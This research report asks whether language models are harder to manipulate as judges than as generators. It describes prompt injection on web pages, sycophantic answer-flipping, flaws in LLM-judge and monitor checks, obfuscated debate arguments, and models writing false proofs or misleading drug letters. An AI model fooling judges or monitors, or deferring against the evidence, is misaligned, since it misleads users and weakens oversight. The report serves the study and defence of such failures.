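# Are language models harder to manipulate as judges than as generators?

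## What judging and generating mean, and how to compare them fairly

Language models are programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and use them to produce more text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. Most people know them for writing and answering questions, but companies and researchers also use them as checkers that grade exam answers, review code, screen requests for harm and monitor other models. The checker is often another copy of the model that wrote the text. Such a checker protects against misleading material only if that material is less likely to fool the model when it checks than when it writes.

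There is some reason to hope that language models are harder to manipulate as judges than as generators. Suppose a user asks a model to summarise a web page on which a stranger has planted a line telling AI assistants to recommend a certain shop. The model recommends the shop, but when it is shown the same page again and asked only whether it contains an attack, it answers that it does. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of such pages, found that models recognised the attack in this way in about three quarters of the cases in which they had followed a planted instruction. How far this pattern extends to other misleading content depends on what counts as judging and as being misled.

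### Roles and manipulations

A language model is a generator when it answers, writes or acts for a user, and a judge when it assesses existing content. The same model can do both. A generator's output may be an essay, a piece of code or a click on a web page. Judges differ in what they receive and what they return.

| Kind of judge | What it receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | One item | A label, such as "attack" or "harmless" |
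| Grader | A piece of work, usually with a marking scheme | A score |
| Comparer | Two or more candidate answers | The better one |
| Verifier | A claim or solution, sometimes with a reference answer | "Correct" or "incorrect" |
| Critic | A piece of work | A description of its flaws |
| Monitor | Another model's actions or reasoning | An alarm, or a score for suspicion |
| Reward model | The output of a model in training | A number that the training pushes upwards |

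Manipulation here means content that changes a model's output without changing what the right output is. A user can apply social pressure by insisting that a correct answer is wrong. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model goes along with what a user says or seems to want, against the evidence. A question can rest on a false premise, such as asking why a drug cures a disease it does not cure. Persuasive wording makes weak work look strong through confidence, polish or borrowed authority. A prompt injection is an instruction placed in material the model was meant only to read, like the line about the shop.

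The last form doesn't require a deceptive author. If a developer generates a hundred answers and keeps the one a judge scores highest, or trains a generator to raise the judge's scores, the process favors both good answers and answers that happen to exploit the judge's mistakes.

The definition leaves some cases unclear, because a user who says "I think the answer is C" does supply a little evidence for C. Experimenters mostly avoid this problem by using items with known correct answers and counting any move away from those answers as a failure, whatever caused it.

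### Why a judge might resist better

Much of the optimism about judges rests on the generation-verification gap, the observation that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) compared this to the computer science classes P, which contains problems whose answers a computer can find quickly, and NP, which contains problems whose answers it can check quickly. A completed sudoku, for example, takes moments to check, however long it took to fill in. Similarly, a person who could never steer a robot through a backflip can recognise a good one. They proposed having two AI systems argue before a human, with a model predicting the human's verdict when human time runs short. They assumed that this model could be weaker than the debaters, because judging a debate is easier than debating.

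Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, made the case more broadly in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could not play, and buyers can compare phones they could not build. Leike's most telling example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. A paper takes perhaps a thousand hours to write and its reviews take about twelve, yet separate committees agree on acceptance 77% of the time. This agreement doesn't show that their decisions are correct, though, since two committees with the same blind spot will agree about the papers that exploit it.

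Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) give direct evidence of the gap in language models in *The Future of Facts*. They separate three versions of it: factual (recognising a name versus recalling it), computational (checking a proof versus finding it) and aesthetic (preferring better prose versus writing it). They taught open models invented facts and found that the models could confirm a fact before they could produce it. One plausible reason is that a verdict is a choice between two words, while an answer is a sequence of choices from the whole vocabulary. Davidson and colleagues also asked GPT 5.4 about basketball scores from around 2013. It produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted a true score 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time.

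Results in mathematics are similar. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked their own solutions to hard problems, and the share of steps they judged correctly was consistently higher than the share they had got right. A checker that approved every step would agree with the human annotators as often as the steps were right, so a higher figure means that the model caught real errors. When most steps are wrong, however, a checker that rejected every step would also score higher than the share that were right.

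A judge has two further advantages that have little to do with computation. It usually starts in a fresh context, without an earlier answer or a half-finished task, and it gets a narrow question that may name the very fault to look for. There is only modest evidence that a fresh context helps on its own. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) gave reviewers 30 pieces of code, documentation and scripts with 150 planted errors. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that are real. A model reviewing its own work scored 27.1% in the session that had produced it and 28.6% in a new one, a difference that chance could explain. The gap was clearer when the model reviewed its work a second time in the original session and scored 21.7%, as Song reports in *Cross-Context Review* (2026). The study is small, and Song had to discard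 one run because its records were unreliable.

### Why "easier" does not mean "harder to fool"

However, a judge that is a copy of the generator processes the same text with the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training). If training has left the model inclined to trust confident prose, it keeps that inclination when it judges. The judge also cannot avoid the manipulation, because it is part of the text the judge has to read.

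The generation-verification gap is an average over ordinary answers, but a manipulator looks for the exceptions. If a judge wrongly approves one bad answer in twenty, someone who submits a single bad answer will succeed 5% of the time. Someone who tries twenty different bad answers, each with the same independent chance, will get at least one through about 64% of the time, even though the judge is just as accurate.

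In a small experiment, Irving and colleagues trained an image classifier to name a handwritten digit from six visible pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, it was right 59.4% of the time, and its mistakes were fairly scattered. Then two programs, one honest and one lying about the digit, took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The honest program won 88.9% of the time, so an opponent that exposes lies can greatly help a weak judge. But the successful lies clustered on a few confusions, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9.

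Their whole proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which they present as an empirical matter that may hold in one setting and fail in another. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how the claim can fail when a dishonest debater uses an obfuscated argument, spreading an error across such a long chain of reasoning that the opponent cannot efficiently show the judge which step is false.

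Leike concedes something similar. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature, and encrypting a picture of a dog is far easier than telling whether scrambled data hides one. He adds that inputs constructed by an adversary may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones, though perhaps still easier to evaluate than to generate. A comment under the link post *A minimal viable product for alignment* argues that selecting research because it looks promising to a reviewer also selects for whatever fools the reviewer, and that evaluation then loses its advantage. A reply in the same thread says it is very unclear how big that problem is for alignment research.

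Even without an adversary, models are not always better at judging than at generating. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes easier verification as the usual finding, but also cites a study in which models were better at writing checks for software than at classifying which checks were correct. When Davidson and colleagues replaced an invented fact with a new version, the models stopped producing the old answer but kept confirming both the old and new ones. Judges can also be easy to fool when the check itself is very simple. Those in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) were given the reference answer and still accepted superficial responses that answered nothing.

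### What changes along with the role

Experiments that switch a model from generating to judging usually change other things too. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) gives a model the same counterargument either as a user's reply to its answer or beside that answer in a request to pick the better of the two. The second version no longer attributes the counterargument to the user, puts everything in a single turn, and no longer presents the answer as something the model has just said. Any of these changes might explain a difference in the results. Across the literature, four differences tend to occur together.

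One difference is whether the model is judging or acting. When an agent reads a web page to complete a task, text on the page may look like part of that task. A classifier only outputs a label, so it can't follow an instruction to buy something or send an email, but it might still follow one to answer "harmless".

Another difference is whether a user is addressing the model or the model is not part of the exchange. The 2026 study *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* isolates this factor by attributing the same false claim either to the user or to another source.

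If other sources sway a model just as much, then by that study's reasoning, at least part of what people call sycophancy is a general tendency to update on whatever the prompt contains. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) tests a finer version of this comparison by changing a professor's stated belief from "I believe" to "they believe" and keeping the rest of the prompt the same. Earlier experiments reviewed in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found more sycophancy with the first person than with the third.

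Judges also usually know what to look for. In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025), GPT-4o objected to 11.0% of flawed premises and DeepSeek-V3 to 40.5% when the prompt didn't mention them. Rates were much higher when the models were instructed to check for errors. The models were answering a user's question in both conditions, so a warning can produce much of what looks like a judge's advantage.

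Finally, a model may assess its own work or someone else's. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), models rated code patches, and AUROC was used to measure how well the ratings separated patches that passed their tests from patches that failed. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It was 0.99 when the patch appeared in a fresh context, 0.92 when the model had written it in an earlier turn, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated it in one response. The patch's position in the conversation mattered, but telling the model that it was the author made little difference.

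If the benefit of judging comes from the warning, a developer can put the warning in the generator's instructions and may not need a judge. If it comes from the fresh context, a second copy of the same model may be enough. If it comes from having no task to carry out, the developer needs a separate judge.

### Matched comparisons and what to measure

The fairest test available is a matched comparison, which gives the same model the same misleading content in both roles. Without matching, a judge may look robust because its items were easier or its model was stronger. A good design also includes a clean copy of every item. Chen and colleagues pair each attacked page with the same page minus the injection, so that a detector cannot succeed by relying on differences in topic between attacked and clean pages.

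The clean copies matter because resistance alone is trivial to achieve. In an invented example, three judges review 100 code patches, 50 of which contain a bug. The manipulation is a code comment saying that the security team has already approved the patch. The judges read all the patches without the comment, then read the buggy ones again with it.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
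| Buggy patches flagged, no comment | 50 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Sound patches flagged, no comment | 50 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Buggy patches flagged, with comment | 50 of 50 | 36 of 50 | 27 of 50 |
| Flags that the comment reversed | 0 of 50 (0%) | 9 of 45 (20%) | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Buggy patches approved, with comment | 0 of 50 (0%) | 14 of 50 (28%) | 23 of 50 (46%) |

Judge A flags every patch, so no manipulation can make it approve one, but it is useless as a judge. Its recall, the share of bad items that it flags, is 100%, but so is its false-positive rate, the share of good items that it wrongly flags. The ranking of Judges B and C depends on the row. C reverses fewer of its flags than B but approves more buggy patches, most of which it would have missed without any manipulation. The last row gives the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the manipulation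 produces the intended output. Some studies count only items that the judge handled correctly before the manipulation, as the second-to-last row does, and their figures are not comparable with those that count every attempt.

Verdicts can also change when the input hasn't. Suppose Judge B reads the buggy patches again, still without the comment, and approves 4 of the 45 it flagged the first time. Then the 9 reversals under attack overstate the comment's effect, and a fairer estimate is about 5. If a study reports how often verdicts flipped under manipulation but includes no repeat run without it, some of those flips may be noise.

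Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved much like Judge A in Chen and colleagues' detection test, where it flagged 67% of clean pages in their HTML form. Its overall accuracy implies that it also flagged about 98% of attacked pages, which would look excellent on its own. The models in *RPCBench* (2026), which had to notice flawed premises in requests for recommendations, showed the opposite profile. On 400 matched pairs, they detected 49.45% of the flaws and objected to only 0.55% of the sound requests, so when they did object, the request was usually flawed.

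How useful a verifier is at a given error rate depends on how common bad items are. Davidson and colleagues account for this by subtracting from a verifier's accuracy the accuracy it would get by always giving the more common verdict. Based on their basketball figures, GPT 5.4 would be right 84% of the time if half of the scores it checked were false, compared with 50% for always giving the same verdict. If only one score in ten were false, it would be right about 81% of the time, while a program that accepted every score would be right 90% of the time.

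Generators need an equivalent control, because a model that never changes its answer resists every misleading rebuttal but also ignores every valid correction. Kim and Khashabi therefore count answer changes separately for initially correct and initially incorrect answers.

Ordinary accuracy is a poor measure of how well a judge resists manipulation. The judges in *Gaming the Judge* (2026) had similar F1 scores on unaltered material but differed in how much manipulation shifted their verdicts. (Accepting a failed task is a "false positive" in that study and a "miss" in this report.) A fixed set of manipulations can also make a judge look more robust than it is, so the stricter tests use adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises based on the target's responses.

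Averages also hide whether the judge and generator fail on the same items. Suppose a manipulation fools a generator on 20 items in 100 and a judge on 10. If the failures are independent, the judge will miss about 2 of the generator's bad outputs, but if all the judge's failures are among the generator's 20, it will miss 10. Detecting this correlated failure requires comparing results item by item. It can occur even when the judge and generator come from different companies. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were each more than 90% accurate on questions about stock-market prices, but failed on the same questions more than twice as often as expected by chance.

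## The same argument as a user's rebuttal and as one side of a comparison

Users often pressure chatbots by insisting that a correct answer is wrong. Kim and Khashabi tested eight models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek with the same counterarguments, presented either as a user's rebuttal or as one side of a comparison for the model to judge. The models gave way to bad arguments less often as judges than when answering a user, but the rate at which they gave way to good arguments fell by nearly as much.

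### How the experiment worked

Kim and Khashabi drew 300 questions from each of five multiple-choice datasets, which cover common sense, logic, medicine and general academic subjects. Each model answered the questions and wrote out its reasoning. For each model, the researchers then picked questions that another model had answered differently, and used the other model's reasoning as the counterargument. Nobody wrote these arguments to deceive, so they resemble honest disagreement more than an attack. The original answer was right and the counterargument wrong in roughly half of the pairs, and the reverse was true in the rest.

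In the "full rebuttal" version, the user replied with the counterargument and asked the model to weigh it against the earlier analysis and choose a final option. In the judge version, the model received the question and both responses in a new prompt and was asked which was correct.

The overall switch rate is the share of pairs in which the model ends up with the counterargument's answer. Kim and Khashabi also calculate this share separately for pairs in which the original answer was right, where a switch is a mistake, and pairs in which it was wrong, where a switch is a correction. They subtract the first share from the second to get what they call the correction rate, which measures how well the model tells good counterarguments from bad ones. A model that always switched, never switched or switched at random would score zero. Most studies of sycophancy report only a single flip rate,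 as *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* points out, so readers cannot work out a correction rate.

These are the averages over the eight models, with the last column in percentage points:

| How the model met the counterargument | All switches | Mistaken switches | Corrections | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, as a judge | 43.6% | 31.1% | 55.7% | 24.6 |
| Full rebuttal | 56.1% | 45.2% | 66.4% | 21.1 |
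| Rebuttal with half of the reasoning cut | 43.3% | 34.3% | 51.9% | 17.6 |
| Formal rebuttal with only the answer | 24.1% | 16.4% | 31.7% | 15.2 |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 53.8% | 42.5% | 64.5% | 22.0 |
| Short remark on where the two arguments diverge | 48.6% | 38.1% | 58.8% | 20.8 |
| "The answer should be C." | 84.5% | 75.7% | 92.9% | 17.1 |

### Fewer switches of both kinds

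The models switched in 56.1% of pairs after a full rebuttal and chose the counterargument in 43.6% as judges. Seven of the eight models switched more often than they chose the counterargument as judges, although chance could explain the difference for DeepSeek V3. GPT-4o mini was the exception, switching in 37.6% of pairs and choosing the counterargument in 46.1%.

Most of this 12.5-point drop reflects a general reluctance to switch answers. As judges, the models made about 14 points fewer mistaken switches but also about 11 points fewer corrections, so the net correction rate rose by only 3.5 points. Since about half of the original answers were right, this implies that roughly 62% of final answers were correct when the models acted as judges, compared with 61% after a rebuttal.

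The 3.5-point gain comes entirely from two models. Llama 3.3 70B's correction rate rose from 11.3 to 26.3 and Llama 4 Scout's from 22.4 to 35.8. As generators, both had accepted most full rebuttals, whether right or wrong. The other six models switched less often as judges but were no better at telling which arguments justified a switch. They made 7.5 points fewer mistaken switches and 7.7 points fewer corrections, so their average barely changed, from 22.6 after a rebuttal to 22.5 as judges.

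Reluctance to abandon the original answer can still be useful. A user who sends only wrong arguments succeeds 31% of the time against the judge and 45% of the time against the generator. Whether the judge also gives better answers depends on how often the original answer was right. If the average rates stayed the same and a model's original answers were right on 80% of disputed questions, it would end up right on about 66% of them as a judge and 57% after full rebuttals. If its original answers were right on only 20%, the judge would do worse, at 58% against 64%. The two roles do equally well when the original answer is right about 43% of the time. Kim and Khashabi advise users who want to correct a model to open a new session and present the dispute as an evaluation. That is good advice when the model is usually right, but less so on questions it usually gets wrong.

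### Answer order, room to reason and wording

The side-by-side prompt labels the two answers "First Response" and "Second Response", and Kim and Khashabi report no run with the order reversed. If the original answer always came first, a judge with a mild preference for the first response would appear to resist counterarguments. It would make fewer mistaken switches and also fewer corrections, as the six models did. A preference for the second response could likewise explain GPT-4o mini's results. Running every pair in both orders would show whether position caused these patterns.

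The two prompts also differ in how much written reasoning they allow. In the judge prompt, the model is asked to analyse both lines of reasoning before it concludes, while in the full rebuttal it is asked to reply with only the answer letter. Some of the judge's small gain in discernment may therefore come from writing out its reasoning, which a developer could also let a generator do.

The wording of the rebuttal to a generator mattered far more than whether the model was a generator or a judge. A formal rebuttal that gave only the other answer, with a request to consider it alongside the earlier analysis, changed 24.1% of answers. The sentence "The answer should be C." contains the same information and changed 84.5%. This 60-point gap is nearly five times the gap between generator and judge. One possible reason is that the short sentence reads like an instruction or a teacher's correction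 rather than an invitation to reconsider. Kim and Khashabi didn't test the short rebuttals on judges, so there is no matching judge figure for the 84.5%.

The models responded to the quality of an argument as well as its tone. Kim and Khashabi had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, score the reasoning on both sides in 319 of the full-rebuttal cases, on a 25-point scale. The rebuttal's reasoning scored 0.9 points higher on average than the original's when the tested model switched, and 2.6 points lower when it kept its answer.

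### Judging what a person said

Multiple-choice questions are a narrow test because much of what people ask chatbots has no answer key. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each model first commented on the narrator's behavior as that of an unspecified person, then received the same post as a message from the user, with no further instruction. When models had faulted the narrator, they often did not fault the user, withholding the criticism in 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 46.3% (Llama 3.3 70B) of such cases. The reverse almost never happened. Telling the model about the user's recent mood widened the gap for most models, and loneliness and distress had the largest effects.

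It is hard to say whether the judges were right, even though the result appears to clearly favor the judge role. As a judge, Claude faulted the narrator in 94% of posts, while Qwen 2.5 7B did so in only 58%, so Claude may simply have been harsh. The user's message also didn't include the request for an assessment, so some of the softer replies may have answered a different question.

Small changes to the question a judge is asked can also change its verdict. In *From Fact to Judgment*, Rabbani, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür (2025) took 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions, each with a true and a false answer. In one version, the model read a statement that a given answer to the question was correct, and decided whether the statement was correct. In the other, it read a two-line chat in which Speaker 1 asked the question and Speaker 2 gave the same answer, and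 decided whether Speaker 2 was correct. In both versions, the model is a judge and the user expresses no opinion.

| Model | True answers accepted, statement → speaker | False answers accepted, statement → speaker | Average accuracy, statement → speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60.2% → 75.1% | 19.6% → 32.7% | 70.2% → 71.2% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 56.6% → 75.4% | 9.5% → 21.4% | 73.5% → 77.0% |
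| Gemma 3 12B | 73.6% → 84.4% | 24.1% → 35.6% | 74.8% → 74.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.0% → 37.0% | 20.3% → 22.2% | 57.4% → 57.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.3% → 25.7% | 16.5% → 14.4% | 57.4% → 55.6% |

Three of the five models accepted falsehoods 11 to 13 points more often when they were attributed to a speaker than when they were presented as bare statements. These models also accepted more truths, so their average accuracy hardly changed, except for a modest gain in Mistral Small 3. Llama 3.1 8B became slightly less likely to accept either truths or falsehoods. As in Kim and Khashabi's experiment, the framing mainly changed how readily the models agreed. Rabbani and colleagues interpret the shift towards agreement as sycophancy, because random sensitivity to wording would not shift answers so consistently in one direction. But the speaker is a stranger to the model, and agreeing would win nobody's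 approval. The experiment also tested only small models on short factual questions. Rabbani and colleagues chose these models because developers often use cheap models as judges.

### Arguing with a judge after its verdict

In a side-by-side comparison, the judge gets no reply to its verdict. Rabbani and colleagues added one. Whenever a model had judged correctly, they told it that its previous answer was incorrect and asked it to reevaluate. GPT-4o mini then kept only about a tenth of its correct verdicts on true statements and a third of those on correct speakers. Llama 3.1 8B kept almost none in either case. Only two verdicts were available, so a model that believed the message had to switch to the wrong one. Because every rebuttal was misleading, the test cannot show whether the models would have accepted valid corrections more readily.

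Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, ran a better-controlled test. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each chose the better response in 100 pairs of chatbot responses from two standard benchmarks. Dutta and Moharir then reopened the cases in several ways. When they repeated the original prompt, 2 of 200 verdicts changed, and when they asked the judge in neutral terms to reconsider, none did. This rules out ordinary noise as the cause of the later results.

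Their challenges all argued for the response that the judge had rejected. Some only expressed doubt, some said that outside experts disagreed, and some gave reasons. Overall, the challenges reversed 49% of verdicts, and the appeal to experts alone reversed 74%. On the pairs that people had labelled, the judges' agreement with human preferences fell from 67% to 48% after the appeal to experts. The judges reversed 45% of the verdicts that matched the human choice and 54% of those that didn't. This 9-point difference is a rough counterpart of Kim and Khashabi's correction rate, and it suggests that the judges barely distinguished verdicts that needed changing from those that didn't. The judges' stated confidence was uninformative too, because it stayed between 70 and 100 out of 100 in every case.

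In this design, a judge that abandons its verdict has to move to the response that the challenger names, so a flip doesn't show whether the challenger is steering the judge towards that response or only making it change its verdict. Dutta and Moharir therefore ran a control in which they chose the named response without regard to the verdict, so that about half of the challenges argued for the response the judge had already preferred. In this control, 19.4% of verdicts flipped, and 31.7% flipped after an appeal to experts. But the final verdicts matched the named response 49.4% of the time, slightly less than the 51.3% under neutral reconsideration. By these figures, about 9% of all verdicts moved towards the named response and about 11% moved away from it, so the challenges made the judges change their verdicts but did not control the direction of the change.

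The two runs are difficult to reconcile. If about half of the challenges in the control opposed the verdict, only around 18% of those succeeded, compared with 49% in the main run, where every challenge opposed it. Dutta and Moharir reasonably treat the main run as a stress test and the control as the check on steering, but the size of the effect for a typical hostile challenge remains uncertain. Repeated challenges also don't steadily increase the number of changed verdicts. In a sequence of three challenges, 10.2% of verdicts differed from the original after an expression of doubt, 39.0% after an appeal to experts, and 18.6% after a final round of reasons, so many judges had returned to their original verdicts.

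If a grading system lets the author of the work appeal to the same model in the same conversation, the judge faces much the same pressure as a chatbot whose user disagrees with it. Using a new judge that sees the work but not the argument about the first verdict avoids this.

### Whether the user is the cause

If models give in to rebuttals because of a tendency to please the user, then removing the user from the prompt should remove most of the problem. Several experiments partly do this by changing the grammar of the prompt.

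Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Don't Tell*, wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable topics, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds. They turned each question into ten statements that varied in certainty, in whether "I" or "the user" held the belief, and in whether the statement affirmed or denied the claim. Two models graded the replies of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 15. Replies to the questions showed almost no sycophancy, while replies to the statements scored 24 percentage points higher on average. Scores rose as the statements became more certain. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" made only a small difference.

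The same ordering appeared when Dubois and colleagues tried these changes as remedies. Having the model rewrite a statement as a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic, while rewriting "I" as "the user" reduced it less than that instruction did. Part of the advantage of questions comes from how sycophancy is measured, because a question gives the model no opinion to agree with. In the most effective version, one model rewrote the statement and a second model received only the question. Developers who can remove the user's opinion this way should consider doing so, but the result isn't evidence that the model has learned to resist pressure from users. Since the topics have no correct answers, the experiment also can't show whether the replies became more accurate.

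*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) extends the contrast between asking and telling to longer exchanges. Users who argued for a position received sycophantic replies two to three times as often as users who asked directly for the model's opinion. But Kimi K2 took positions of its own more often when the user argued, and Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes pushed back.

A third-person prompt can also change how the model refers to itself. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) assigned models one side of a debate and had a user disagree with them four times without giving reasons. Under a prompt that encouraged independent thinking, Llama 3.1 8B held its side for an average of 2.81 of the five turns. This rose to 4.56 turns when the prompt asked it to reason as a person called Andrew. Stronger models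 had little to gain. GPT-4o averaged 4.90 turns with the first prompt and 4.83 as Andrew. The persona showed no clear benefit when the user's question contained a hidden false assumption. When models failed to correct the assumption, Hong and colleagues asked them directly whether it was true. Depending on the model, they recognised it as false 51% to 75% of the time. Ignorance may therefore explain a good part of the failures, but many occurred even though the model could recognise the assumption as false.

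*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* tests more directly whether it matters that a claim comes from the user. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad took questions that two versions of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 could answer correctly, then added an endorsement of a wrong answer and varied its source. The user influenced the models somewhat more than an unnamed acquaintance did, but professors, textbooks and lookup tools influenced them far more than either. When the user and a credible source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly chose the source's. Models were also more likely to follow a source when the prompt gave it a better track record.

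In a further experiment, the prompt said that only a private grader would see the answer and that the user never could. The user's wrong suggestion swayed the models about as much as before. Separate questions and a small points game, in which the best move depended on the audience, checked that the models had understood who was reading. This is good evidence against the idea that models knowingly flatter whoever is watching. It is weaker evidence against the idea that training for human approval created the habit, since a habit can persist without an audience. Both versions of the prompt also said that only factual correctness would count, which may have weakened any motive to please.

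If deference to users is mostly part of a general readiness to update, reducing it should also reduce useful updating. Shapira and colleagues found this across models. In a set where half of the user's suggestions were correct, Opus 5 adopted the user's position 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78%. When the suggestions came from credible sources, the figures were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but like Kim and Khashabi's judges, it also rejects corrections it should accept. System prompts against sycophancy had the same side effect, even though they mentioned only the user.

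Deference to users is also linked to responsiveness to experts and reference works inside smaller models. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, Shapira and colleagues used examples of deference to users to find 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported it, and set them to zero. The models then deferred less to users and did about as well as before on general tests, but they also became less responsive to experts and reference works, even when those were right.

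Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, followed a user's opinion through three open models of similar size, each of which processes text in a series of layers. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on the same question with and without a wrong opinion from the user, then copied its internal state at the end of the prompt from the run without the opinion into the run with it, one layer at a time. Copying began to restore the correct answer at around layer 12. In a comparison run with no opinion, where they had only swapped the letters attached to two answers, copying had almost no effect before layer 17, where the model starts to retrieve its answer. The opinion therefore takes effect several layers before the model starts retrieving its answer, and it biases the retrieval. Attention heads are the components in each layer that carry information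 from one part of the text to another. Disabling a small set of early heads removed most of the sycophancy in Llama and reduced accuracy only slightly, while in the other two models the signal was spread over more heads.

Largely the same heads were involved whether the user gave the opinion with the question or in a later turn, and even when the user described the wrong answer without naming it. When the user just asked "Are you sure?", only four of the ten most influential early heads were the same as for a stated opinion. Several of the others strongly encoded the model's original answer once the user expressed doubt, which suggests they help to suppress it.

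Chen, Ying and colleagues studied models answering questions, and the same heads may not matter when a model judges. If they do, a side-by-side comparison would block one of these two routes, because a judge in a fresh context hasn't yet given an answer that "Are you sure?" could suppress. A wrong answer in the material can still bias the judge. Dutta and Moharir's judges had already given a verdict, and they abandoned it about as often when the challenge supported it as when the challenge opposed it.

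## False premises: working from them and checking them

A false premise is easier to miss than an open objection to an answer, because the user takes it for granted and asks about something else. If a patient asks why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, a brand name for the same drug, a model can invent a reason or point out that the two don't differ. Models that go along with such premises often reject them when asked about them directly. Most of this apparent advantage for judging seems to come from the direct question rather than the role of judge. Part of it is also a bias toward rejecting premises, because models asked to check them reject many true ones too.

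### Claims that models reject when asked separately

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration that models can make false claims to support their own wrong answers, even when no user misleads them. It tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions: whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. Each question takes several steps to work out, but the models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" and explained afterwards. ChatGPT got 60% of the questions wrong and GPT-4 83%, and both supported their wrong answers with false claims. GPT-4 wrote, for example, that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745.

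The researchers then extracted these claims and asked the same model about them in a new session, with questions such as whether 13 divides the number. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Zhang and colleagues call this hallucination snowballing, in which the first wrong word acts as a premise and the model then generates false claims to support it.

The comparison favors the judge in two ways. Testing one factor is much easier than showing that a number is prime, so the judge had a simpler problem than the generator. The scores also cover only false claims, so a model that rejected every claim would have scored 100%.

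Adding "Let's think step by step" to the generator's prompt cut the average error rate from 60% to 9% for ChatGPT and from 83% to 4% for GPT-4, without any judge. When asked in a new session, GPT-4 still recognised 55 of its 58 remaining mistakes. By default, many newer models work through a problem before answering, so they are less likely to commit to an answer in the first word.

In other cases the user supplies the premise. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) chose 50 drugs, each with one brand name and one generic name. For each drug, they asked five models to write a persuasive letter saying that the brand-name version had new side effects and that people should take the generic instead. Their earlier work had found that these models could match the two names almost perfectly, so the models had the knowledge to object that both were the same drug. GPT-4,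 GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini still wrote all 50 letters, and Llama 3 8B wrote 47. Llama 3 70B refused most often, in 21 cases.

These letters don't show that the models believed the premise, because a model can treat a request for persuasive text as a writing exercise, as a person might in a debating club. The letters would still mislead a patient who read them.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and standard tests reward guessing more than admitting uncertainty. This is a possible reason why models answer when they should object. Their argument is about cases where the model is unsure of the answer, but a model that mostly earns credit for answering could plausibly learn to answer questions with doubtful premises too.

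### False theorems and false news

Spotting the flaw in the drug requests takes one remembered fact, but false premises in mathematics can be much harder to check. For *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) collected problems from 2025 competitions and had GPT-5 mini rewrite each one as a request to prove something false. A medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad then refined the altered problems and removed those whose flaws were too easy to detect, leaving 504. For example, one original problem was to prove that a certain kind of polynomial has a non-real root, and the altered version was to prove that all its roots are real.

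GPT-5 did best of the ten models, but it produced a "proof" for 29% of the false statements. The rate was 38% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 43% for Grok 4 and 70% for DeepSeek V3.1. Difficulty explains some of these failures. Among the problems that call for a full proof, GPT-5 accepted 48% of the false versions when it had failed to solve the original and 22% when it had solved it. The 22% is more troubling because in those cases the model had shown it could handle the mathematics.

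A model can even affirm a false statement after doing all the work needed to refute it, as one expert found with o3-deep-research in *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of university-level proofs.

Greater mathematical skill has not removed the problem. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes MathArena, a platform that keeps testing new models on mathematics. GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, but models on the platform still frequently claimed to have proved false statements based on recent research papers.

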